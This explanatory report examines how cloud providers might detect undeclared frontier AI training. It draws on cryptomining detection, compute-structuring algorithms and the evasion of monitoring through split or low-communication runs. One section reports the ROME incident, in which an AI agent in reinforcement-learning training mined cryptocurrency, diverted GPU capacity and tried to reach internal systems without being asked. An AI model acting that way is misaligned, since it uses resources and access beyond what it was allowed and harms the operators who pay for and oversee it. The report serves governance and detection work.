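A wrong flag harms the provider and its customer, while the public bears most of the risk from a missed run. Without a legal penalty for missed runs, the provider has little reason to set a low threshold for flagging workloads. A regulator that wants a lower threshold would have to require it, or protect providers from legal claims over honest mistakes in reporting.

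Using one alarm threshold for every action would be a poor compromise. A provider could set a low threshold for asking a customer for an explanation, and report or suspend the customer only when several independent measurements contradict the customer's declaration. It would accept many false alarms at the low threshold because each takes only a short exchange of messages to resolve.

Knowing what normal work looks like can matter more than the exact alarm level. Kimpson tested a range of levels, from one that 1% of the declared-work windows in a calibration recording would exceed to one that 10% would exceed. At every level, the monitor caught every hidden training episode. It raised no false alarms during text generation and at most four during idle time, partly because three of five consecutive windows had to exceed the level to trigger an alarm. The test used one GPU and a small model,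 so the choice of level might matter more for a cloud provider.

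## How cloud providers detect cryptocurrency mining

Cloud providers have much more experience with cryptocurrency mining than with frontier training runs, which are rare and which no provider has published figures on how well it can find. They scan customers' machines for mining automatically, send warnings, suspend projects and answer appeals.

Miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a cryptocurrency's ledger. For currencies that use proof of work, such as Bitcoin, a mining program combines the block's data with a guessed number and runs them through a hash function, a calculation whose output looks random. If the output is below a target value, the miner earns new coins. If not, the program changes the number and tries again. With a 256-bit hash and a target of T,

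expected number of guesses = 2^256 / T

A mining program repeats one short calculation for as long as it runs. Most miners also join a pool, a group that shares the work and the reward, and have to stay in contact with its server. The ten largest pools accounted for 84% of mining in early 2019, according to *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019).

### Why providers look for it

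Mining on ordinary computers rarely earns back their cost, but it can be very profitable when someone else pays. A provider that finds a miner has therefore often found a stolen account or a customer who does not plan to pay. Kumar (2021), in *Violation of our Free Terms of Service by mining cryptocurrency from VM*, posted a suspension notice in which Google described mining as a frequent sign of fraudulent accounts and payment methods. Kumar's machine had one virtual processor, so Google was checking even very small customers.

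In November 2021, Google reported that attackers were mining cryptocurrency on 43 of 50 compromised servers in its cloud, according to Aragon Research's *Google Cloud*. In September 2022, Google's figure for mining was 65% of compromised accounts, according to Blockworks' *Google now offering $1M crypto mining attack protection*. These figures cover only compromised servers and accounts, so they don't measure how many customers mine. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025 and used stolen account credentials.

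The large clouds also restrict mining in their contracts:

- AWS (2026) bans it in its service terms, without exceptions.
- Google Cloud requires prior written approval. It exempts proof of stake, a way of running a cryptocurrency that needs little computing.
- Microsoft has required approval since 1 December 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft bans cryptocurrency mining on Azure without pre-approval* (2022). It considers requests only for testing and research on security detection, as TechSpot reported.

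A provider that detects mining on these services can usually act without investigating the miner's purpose.

### What each method reads

Only one method in the table scans the customer's memory from outside the machine. The last column is partly inferred, because Google states the exclusion of confidential machines only for its memory scan.

| Method | What it reads | Scans customer memory? | Main limit | Confidential virtual machines |
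|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool connections (Google, AWS) | Domain lookups and network addresses | No | Shows contact with a pool, not mining itself | Should still work |
| Agent inside the machine (AWS) | Events on the machine, including connections | No | Has to run on the customer's system | Only if the customer runs the agent |
| Hypervisor scan (Google) | Memory, running programs and processor counters | Yes | Limited on Windows, unavailable on Arm processors | Not covered |
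| Job commands (Google) | The command that starts a job | No | Matches only known mining commands | Works where the provider receives the command |
| Processor and GPU load (AWS) | Sustained high use | No | Many ordinary jobs look the same | Usually needs the customer's cooperation |
| Account activity (Google) | Leaked keys, unusual access, usage history | No | Can precede mining without proving it | Should still work |

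### Connections to mining pools

A machine normally looks up a mining pool's domain name before connecting to it. According to AWS's *GuardDuty finding types*, the threat-detection service GuardDuty searches records of these lookups (DNS logs) for pool domains and rates a match as high severity. Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* describes similar checks on domains and network addresses, though the domain check requires customers to turn on DNS logging.

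Lists of known domains miss new ones, so AWS added a machine learning model that scores unfamiliar domains by their popularity, history and links to known cryptocurrency sites (*Amazon GuardDuty introduces machine learning domain reputation model*). AWS also tells customers to watch for ports (numbered channels for network connections) that mining pools commonly use, such as 3333.

A domain match can also come from lawful blockchain work that involves no mining. AWS's *Why did I receive a GuardDuty CryptoCurrency:EC2/BitcoinTool.B!DNS finding type* advises customers who do such work to suppress the alert.

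AWS can get more detail from an agent on the customer's machine, which reports when a process contacts an address linked to cryptocurrency (AWS, *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types*). AWS says nobody can read the memory of virtual machines on its Nitro servers, which would explain why it relies on logs and agents.

### Scanning memory from the hypervisor

Google announced VM Threat Detection in February 2022. Google Cloud describes how the service looks for miners, which comes down to four steps:

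1. The hypervisor reads a virtual machine's memory while the machine is running, first when the customer creates it and then every 30 minutes.
2. The service collects the names of running programs, each program's processor use, processor counters, information about the machine code and hashes of memory pages. A page is a small block of memory.
3. It compares the hashes with those of known mining software. It also searches for patterns, such as fixed numbers that a proof-of-work algorithm needs.
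4. If it finds a match, it tries to identify the program responsible and alerts the customer.

A matching hash identifies a copy of known software, and a matching pattern can identify other programs that use the same algorithm. The service runs outside the virtual machine, so an intruder who controls the machine cannot simply switch it off. It also uses none of the customer's processor time.

The service inspects customer content. Google states that its automated analysis takes memory contents as input, and that it analyzes only what it needs to detect threats. Google first offered the scan as an opt-in preview, according to Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*. The scan is now on by default for Premium tier customers of Google's security service, who can turn it off.

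The scan does not cover confidential virtual machines and would not work on bare metal. Google's list of what it collects includes processor counters but no GPU readings. The scan could still find a GPU miner, because part of the mining program runs on the CPU.

Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* offers eligible customers up to $1 million in credits in any 12-month period to cover the cost of mining attacks that Google failed to report. The program excludes confidential and Windows machines and several other services. An early warning, such as an alert about leaked credentials, also counts as reporting an attack. The offer therefore shows that Google expects to warn customers about most attacks, which it can do without recognizing every miner.

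### Processor and GPU readings

Gangwal and colleagues tested whether processor counters alone could identify mining. On two laptops, they ran miners for 11 cryptocurrencies, as well as 11 other tasks such as video encoding, 3D rendering and molecular simulation. They recorded 28 counters, such as memory-cache misses and mispredicted branches, ten times a second for 30 seconds, and repeated this 50 times for each program.

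A random forest classified every test recording correctly on one laptop and 99.9% of them on the other. Five-second recordings were long enough. The classifier also recognized Bitcoin mining programs by developers whose software was not in its training data, because all Bitcoin miners have to run the same algorithm. But a profile recorded on one processor model did not work on another.

These tests were too small to show how the method would perform in a cloud. The ten test rounds on the first laptop included 550 checks of ordinary tasks, with no false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary tasks would still have about a 6% chance of producing no false alarms in that many checks. At that rate, a provider with a million virtual machines would get 5,000 false alarms each time it checked them all. Exact matching against known mining software should produce far fewer, so providers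 have good reason to use it when they can.

Gangwal and colleagues left GPUs for future work. Rahman and Tajdari's 2026 classifier was trained on GPU readings that included mining, but it put mining in the same category as rendering and scientific simulation, so its 98.2% accuracy does not measure how well it detects mining.

GPU counters should help separate most mining from AI training. Proof-of-work hashing mainly uses integer arithmetic outside the tensor cores, and miners have no gradients to exchange, so a provider would expect a mining GPU to be busy but show little tensor-core activity or traffic to other chips. One exception is Tensority, the algorithm of the cryptocurrency Bytom, which uses matrix multiplication.

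A provider that watched only GPUs would also miss many miners. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of apps on AI model-hosting platforms, found 43 that contained mining code, 42 of them on Hugging Face and one on Replicate. The most common currency was Monero, which can be mined on ordinary processors, with 14 apps. The app on Replicate was set up to run on A100 GPUs.

### Signs in accounts and billing

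Some warning signs appear before mining starts. Google alerts customers when it finds one of their account keys on the public code-sharing site GitHub, when a dormant account becomes active, or when someone changes a service through the anonymous Tor network. A provider has little time to act on these signs. In 58% of the cases Google studied, attackers installed mining software within 22 seconds, according to ITdaily's *Google secures Cloud VMs against cryptomalware via new hypervisor-level solution*.

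Google also scans projects for unusual behavior. According to Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ*, the factors it considers include the types of resources that most legitimate customers use, the project's usage history and the behavior of known malicious projects. A sudden jump toward a customer's quota would stand out against that history. *I am not mining cryptocurrency* (Bobby, 2018) includes a notice listing ten virtual machines in ten regions that Google suspended for mining during the same 21 minutes. Bobby denied mining, and an intruder could have started the machines.

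On managed services, the provider can check the job's description for signs of mining. Google Cloud's *Impact* describes an alert for known mining commands in Cloud Run, which runs customers' containers. The provider needs the command to start the job, so it can check the command without inspecting the customer's memory.

Some customers say that Google flagged them by mistake:

- Harrison (2019), in *Project repeatedly suspended*, was running long computations for a hobby project. Google suspended it four times and reinstated it each time after an appeal.
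- Adarsh S (2020) ran scheduled machine learning jobs. After several flags, Google suspended the whole project.
- The customer who wrote *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining* could not open the logs that might have shown what happened, because the suspension blocked access to them.

These are unverified forum complaints, so they do not show how often Google makes mistakes. Harrison's case is the most convincing because Google kept reversing its decision. Google says its algorithms flag legitimate activity only "in extremely rare instances" and that staff review appeals within two business days.

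### An AI agent that mined during training

In 2025, a firewall detected signs of mining on Alibaba Cloud servers that were training an AI model called ROME, according to *Let It Flow* (2025). The development team was using reinforcement learning to train ROME as an agent that uses software tools and runs code.

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall gave the first signal when it flagged outbound traffic consistent with mining and attempts to reach internal systems. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred across several runs. The team then compared the alert times with its own system readings and training logs and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, though no one had asked it to mine.

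The team also found that the agent had diverted GPU capacity to mining, but it did not say how much or describe any alert from GPU readings. GPU use already rises and falls during reinforcement learning, so a small amount of mining might not stand out. The account comes from the developers and, as far as the paper shows, nobody else has checked it.

The firewall could show that something on the servers was behaving like a miner, but the team needed its own logs to identify the model as the source. A provider would have had only the firewall evidence, and could easily have concluded that a customer was breaking the rules or that someone had stolen the account.

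### How far the comparison with training holds

Detecting mining is most like detecting training in that both can start from signals outside the customer's machine. A miner has to contact its pool, and a large synchronous training run has to exchange gradients between servers. Encryption does not hide either pattern from the provider's network equipment.

A connection to a mining pool is much easier to interpret than training traffic, because a provider can look up the pool's address on a list. Training traffic stays mostly inside the data center, can resemble that of a climate simulation, and can't be identified from a list of addresses.

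Memory scanning is an even poorer model for detecting AI training. Providers can look for constants used in mining because the number of proof-of-work algorithms is limited, and a new currency has to publish its algorithm before others can mine it. AI developers, by contrast, can change their training software without telling anyone. A scan could recognize common AI libraries, but these are also used for inference, so finding one would not show that a customer was training a model. A scan might also expose proprietary code or data, and some large customers' contracts restrict access to these.

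A profile of mining or training built from one chip's processor readings can fail on another chip, so a provider needs examples from many kinds of hardware. Disguising either workload also has a drawback for the customer, although Gangwal and colleagues only expected disguise to reduce a miner's earnings and did not measure the loss.

Account signals differ between cryptocurrency miners and frontier AI developers. A miner on a stolen account may start many small machines in several regions, since the machines don't need to communicate with one another. A frontier developer has usually negotiated its contract well in advance, so the provider expects the machines to be busy and can learn little from a sudden rise in usage.

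Customers also have more reason to cooperate with mining detection. Most of the mining tools protect an account holder from an intruder, so the account holder wants to turn on DNS logging, install an agent and read the alerts. If a regulator asked a provider to look for undeclared training, the provider would be observing the account holder, and could not count on that customer to install the agent or leave it running.

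A provider that detects unapproved mining has found a breach of its terms. Large-scale training is lawful, so correctly identifying a workload as training only gives the provider a reason to check the run's size and the customer's declaration, which matter little for mining.

Google's warning and appeal process would be easier to copy than its detection rules. A provider that copied it should let customers keep reading their own logs, because ROME's developers needed theirs to explain their firewall alerts.

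Providers would also find it harder to learn from missed training runs than from missed mining. A customer who receives an unexpected bill for mining has a reason to report it, and Google can require customers who claim credits to provide forensic evidence, which it uses to improve detection. A developer whose training run went unnoticed has no such reason to come forward, so providers would have to test their detectors themselves. Google already offers customers a harmless program that simulates mining so they can check that the scan works. A provider could test a training detector in the same way, using the known workloads that Heim and colleagues already want providers to run.

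## Linking one training run split across accounts, regions and providers

A provider can scan for cryptocurrency mining one virtual machine at a time, because each miner can work alone. Applying a size threshold to training requires adding up the compute used by the whole run, which may span several accounts, regions or providers. Compute structuring means splitting or altering workloads so that none appears to reach a reporting threshold. In sequential structuring, the parts run one after another, each continuing from the weights the previous part saved. In parallel structuring, the parts run at the same time, each training its own copy of the model and periodically exchanging updates with the others.

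The term comes from banking. US banks have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by breaking large sums into smaller ones, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). In 1985 the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 for not reporting. Banks then reported far more transactions, and their customers tried harder to avoid the reports.

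Developers split many runs for ordinary reasons. A developer may rent from a second provider because the first has no chips left, or train across several data centers because no single site has enough power. A detector can try to find the parts and add them up, but the readings will not show why the developer split the run.

### The two algorithms

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method that uses mostly data providers already hold. Their first algorithm sorts each workload by its total operations, its rate in operations per second, and the bandwidth between its nodes:

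1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the workload is. If the customer declares training, the provider labels it "training".
2. Otherwise, the provider calculates the operations the rented hardware could perform, divides by the duration to get the rate, and looks up the bandwidth.
3. If all three figures reach their thresholds (C for operations, R for rate and B for bandwidth), the label is "training".
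4. If only one or two do, the label is "potentially training".
5. If none does, the label is "non-training".

Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24 operations in this step, a hundredth of the US threshold, because several smaller jobs may add up to a large one.

The second algorithm combines one customer's flagged workloads. For every period between the first start and the last finish, the provider adds up the jobs that ran one after another. It then adds up the jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, D, and finally combines the two groups. The customer goes on the inspection list if, for any of these sums,

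total operations ≥ C, or total operations / combined time ≥ R

Here C is the legal threshold itself, such as 10^26.

Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add fake activity to a training run but cannot reduce the operations, rate and bandwidth the run needs. Rahman and Tajdari object that this defense fails if tenants can fool each host's workload classifier. Their objection is strong when a provider uses chip readings to shorten its list, but weaker for the first algorithm, which relies on rental records that customers can hardly alter.

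That robustness leads to false alarms. Bandwidth alone is enough to label a customer "potentially training", and everyone who books accelerators online gets a fast network, so most AI customers would get the label. Seferis and Fist accept this because they expect there to be few providers and few companies that can pay for frontier training. They support the method by reasoning through scenarios and report no test on real or simulated records.

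### How many customers the rate threshold would flag

The rate threshold is meant for the case that Heim and colleagues raised, a developer who trains partly with one provider and partly with another. Neither provider sees the full number of operations, but each sees a customer computing fast enough to reach the threshold eventually. Seferis and Fist would set R so low that nobody could train a frontier model below it in less than three to four years, by which time other developers would be far ahead. Taking 3.5 years, or 1.1 × 10^8 seconds,

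R = 10^26 / (1.1 × 10^8) ≈ 9 × 10^17 operations per second

About 900 H100s at full speed reach this rate. So do 400 B200s, which fill 50 servers.

A large cloud company probably has many ordinary customers who rent more than R, though nobody has published a count. The largest single block that AWS lets customers book online is 512 GPUs, which exceeds R if the GPUs are B200s. The 480 B200s that trained Solar Open also exceeded R, although they could not have come near the US threshold in the run's 55 days. SAKURA internet's 800-GPU cluster is just below R. Meta's video models, the ICON climate simulation and any large chatbot are far above it.

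R also matters more than the algorithm's layout suggests, because any set of jobs that reaches 10^26 operations in under 3.5 years must have a rate above R. The test of total operations therefore adds nothing until an account is more than 3.5 years old. The rate test has no minimum duration, so a customer who tests 1,000 H100s for an hour goes on the inspection list despite performing at most 3.6 × 10^21 operations.

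The right value depends on how long a secret run could usefully take. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest sensible run:

T = 1 / (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

A run that takes longer than T loses to a shorter one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. At recent growth rates, T is about 4.5 months. Rahman estimates that T would be 740 days under a treaty that sharply slowed AI progress. Seferis and Fist assume developers will want to finish a run within about 18 months.

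| Run the threshold should catch | Rate (operations per second) | H100s at full speed | B200s at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations within 3.5 years | 9 × 10^17 | 900 | 400 |
| Within 740 days | 1.6 × 10^18 | 1,600 | 700 |
| Within 18 months | 2.1 × 10^18 | 2,100 | 940 |
| Within 4.5 months | 8.5 × 10^18 | 8,500 | 3,800 |

Assuming full speed is cautious, because at 34% utilization 900 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A provider that set R for 18 months would avoid many false alarms and still catch any run that fits Seferis and Fist's assumption about developers. It could also apply the rate test only after 10^24 operations, which 900 H100s perform in about 13 days at full speed. That would exclude acceptance tests and short experiments, but not chatbots that run all year.

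### Links between accounts at one provider

Both algorithms start with a customer's identity, so they fail if the provider treats one developer as three customers. Heim and colleagues think a provider can detect a run spread across its own data centers relatively easily, because it holds all the infrastructure and customer records. The 2023 know-your-customer paper says providers probably already look for one entity posing as several customers, since people do this to get around terms of service.

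The table lists records that could connect accounts. The innocent explanations are inferences from how companies normally use clouds.

| Link | What the provider can compare | Innocent explanation | Strength across providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Cards, bank accounts, tax numbers | A parent company or reseller pays for many users | Good, if providers share the data |
| Ownership | The people who own or control each company | One fund has invested in several AI companies | Good, if all providers verify owners |
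| Administrators | Names, devices, internet addresses, login times | A contractor manages several customers | Weak, since people can use separate logins |
| Storage | One account reads a checkpoint that another wrote | A supplier delivers a model to its client | Weak, since each provider sees only the copy leaving or arriving |
| Traffic between regions | Volume, direction and timing of transfers | Backups, or reinforcement learning at two sites | Weak, since each provider sees one end |

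A provider could group accounts that are linked, directly or through other accounts, and add up each group's operations. The calculation is simple, but it can easily combine unrelated customers. Suppose a reseller pays for 300 customers with 50 H100s each. The shared payment link would make them look like one customer with 15,000 H100s, which could perform 1.15 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at full speed, above the US threshold. Ownership links can cause the same error. The US definition of a beneficial owner includes anyone who holds at least 25% of a company, so one investor could connect several rival developers.

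A provider would prevent most of these errors by requiring both an identity link and a technical link before counting two accounts' work as one run. The reseller's 300 customers share a bank account but don't read each other's checkpoints, so they wouldn't be grouped together. If two accounts share an owner, and the second starts by loading 840 GB that the first saved the day before, the provider has good reason to count their work as one run. If the accounts run at the same time, the provider would look for regular transfers in both directions, because backups mostly go one way.

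*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends a stricter starting assumption, that one actor may be coordinating all the workloads at a cloud provider. This may suit treaty inspectors who suspect a government. A commercial provider that added up all its customers' workloads would always exceed every threshold, so it needs evidence for each link it draws between workloads.

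### What changes with a second provider

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can run frontier training. Completing 10^26 operations in 90 days takes an average of about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second, roughly 14 times R. If their assumption holds, at least one provider would therefore see a part above R, the rate test's threshold, even if the providers shared no information.

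The assumption looks doubtful for runs of 10^26 operations. At 34% utilization, such a run takes about 17,000 B200s for 90 days, and the 2,125 servers holding them draw about 30 megawatts. One Texas site that Giga Energy leased to a cloud company has twice that much power. AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent all rent out computing, and CoreWeave, SpaceX, Nscale and IREN have large AI contracts, which makes at least ten possible hosts. Far fewer companies can host the very largest runs of 2026, but the laws apply from 10^26 or 10^25 operations. A provider that hosts only part of a run needs even less capacity.

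Heim and colleagues reach a similar number with a different argument. They expect each new generation of models to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If regulators set the threshold just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every part of a next-generation run below it, and would struggle to find that many without anyone noticing. This argument works for a run ten times the size of the threshold, but not for one only twice the size. Sam McCandlish's account of Anthropic's 2025 models suggests that important models may be close to the threshold or below it.

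Identity checks are also a weak point. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the information providers collect, and that AI tools may make forged documents harder to spot. For the few customers at frontier scale, they suggest the kind of enhanced checks that banks use, including commissioned reports on a company's real owners. Even banks find this difficult, and the US agency that fights money laundering has had trouble with shell companies, which exist on paper and hide their owners.

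Refusals can also go unnoticed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer turned away by one provider can divide its work among others, and that providers' records aren't combined across companies. A provider that shared records of its refusals as well as its sales would close part of that gap.

### What sharing would require

Suppose a developer rents 5,000 H100s from each of three providers for 90 days. Each provider calculates that its chips could perform at most 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and so rules out a run above the US threshold. Together, the chips could perform up to 1.15 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. Calculating the combined maximum requires a report from each provider with the type and number of chips, the dates, the operations and rate, and an identifier for the customer.

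The hardest part of linking a run across providers is identifying the customer consistently. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing legal names with customer identifiers to protect privacy. Providers could match these identifiers only if they all derived them from the same verified fact, such as a tax number or a beneficial owner. Two providers could then use private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, to find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. It finds only exact matches, though, so two shell companies with different names and tax numbers would still look like two customers unless the providers had traced both to the same owner.

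A scheme designed to detect split runs would cover many more customers than one that only verifies the largest. The 2023 know-your-customer paper and Heim and colleagues both argue that the burden of verifying customers would be small because only a handful of companies train at the frontier. But catching the parts of a split run requires reports on much smaller jobs. A customer would reach the 10^24-operation reporting threshold that Seferis and Fist suggest by running about 130 H100s (17 servers) at full speed for 90 days.

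The 2023 paper warns that US antitrust law may also restrict the exchange of customer information between competitors, and large customers' contracts can forbid it. A government body that receives the reports and returns only warnings would reduce both problems, since no provider would learn about a rival's customers. It would need staff; for comparison, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, which receives banks' reports, had a 2024 budget allocation of $229 million that included funding for 350 people.

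No system for cloud providers to share information about AI training appears to be in operation. Providers already share some customer information with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk, according to Heim and colleagues. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, judged that work on identity checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with parallel splitting. Avellar and Grunewald (September 2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, classed audits of the capacity that cloud providers supply to customers as "novel", meaning that nobody currently uses them to verify export controls. They rated the audits' likely effectiveness as medium and called for a platform on which cloud providers could share information, modeled on the way banks share fraud data. US export rules do not yet cover access to chips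 through the cloud, so they give providers no reason to build such a platform.

### Low-communication training

In a sequential split, each part looks like ordinary training, with an all-reduce at every step inside one cluster. A parallel split used to be much easier to detect, because the parts had to exchange updates at every step over links found only inside data centers. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies synchronize. The best-known family is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Kryś and colleagues report that such methods often cut communication by a factor of about 500.

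Seferis and Fist expect the remaining traffic to stay visible. They argue that a frontier model would still exchange a large amount of data after a thousandfold cut, and that the transfers would come at regular intervals. They also argue that a training run normally exchanges almost nothing with the outside world, so one that exchanges more would stand out. The second algorithm depends on the traffic being visible, because it adds up parallel jobs only if they exchange more than D. Seferis and Fist would calculate D from the model's size and the number of updates, then lower it by a few orders of magnitude.

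If a model with 70 billion weights trains for 90 days at one step every ten seconds, the full exchange is 140 GB × 777,600 steps, or 109 petabytes. A thousandth of that is 109 TB, an average of 14 MB per second. Seven busy chatbot servers might send about as much, so the traffic would stand out from a cluster that otherwise sent nothing, but not from a large cloud customer's other traffic. A volume threshold at this level would also flag ordinary work. If Lablup's developers had copied every checkpoint of Solar Open to a second site, they would have moved about 680 TB.

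Timing may not be enough to link the parts of a split run either. Kryś and colleagues report that when INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet, copies of the model synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and they think developers could probably obscure the pattern. They consider parallel splitting hard to detect unless providers share information. Seferis and Fist say their method fails in one case, when the parts of a training run exchange almost no data, and they recommend that governments keep watching for such training.

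OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, with each company coordinating its own run. Neither has published the distances between them. INTELLECT-1 had about 10 billion weights and used GPUs on different continents. According to Rahman, the largest published run based on DiLoCo is Covenant-72B, with 72.7 billion weights and 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of the US one.

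### Cluster-size rules and their alternatives

Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), simulated whether a developer could exceed the legal thresholds with hardware divided among sites too small for any proposed registration rule. Using efficiency losses from published experiments, Rahman found that this was feasible at every threshold. The estimated hardware cost was $31 million for the EU's 10^25 operations, about three times the cost of a normal cluster, and $3.8 billion for the 10^26 in California's law.

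Passing a threshold in this way produces a weaker model than centralized training with the same amount of computation. Rahman estimates that the run at 10^26 would only match the quality of an efficient centralized run at about 2.1 × 10^25. Rahman fitted the simulation's main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated by up to 300 times in model size and 250 times in the number of copies. The broad finding seems more reliable than the prices.

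Rahman disagrees with Seferis and Fist partly because they consider different situations. In Rahman's scenario, the developer owns the hardware and hides it from a regulator who can monitor internet traffic, power and water use, satellite images and heat, and can inspect suspected sites, but has no cloud provider's records. He rates monitoring internet traffic as a very weak defense, partly because most of it is encrypted. In Seferis and Fist's scenario, the developer rents from companies that know which machines it has, how long it has had them and where its traffic goes. Rahman's result is therefore a serious problem for rules that register clusters by size, but much less of a problem for detection that uses cloud billing records. They do disagree about traffic from low-communication training, where Rahman's doubts seem better founded because a small flow is hard to interpret even for the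 company that owns the switches.

His preferred countermeasures do not rely on traffic:

| Measure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Why a divided run is exposed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | The inefficiency requires more chips |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | More sites need more staff, any of whom could report |
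| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | The developer needs more sites for the same model |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | One site may hold evidence of the others |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Encrypted traffic reveals little |

These ratings are Rahman's judgments, and nobody has tested them. MIRI has adopted the memory rule in its proposed treaty, which would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret run, while Rahman's paper puts the increase at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 operations. MIRI also thinks the combined measures make such a run highly unlikely to stay secret. Rahman is more cautious and says no single measure would stop a determined state.

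For runs on rented machines, a chip registry would add little, since the cloud provider already knows where its chips are, but forensic accounting could add more. Rahman proposes that authorities audit organizations suspected of hiding purchases of computing, as they do with suspected money laundering. If a developer rents from three clouds, each provider's billing records cover only part of the spending, but the developer's own books should include the payments to all three. Heim and Egan expected a run above 10^26 operations to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which would be difficult to leave out of a company's accounts.
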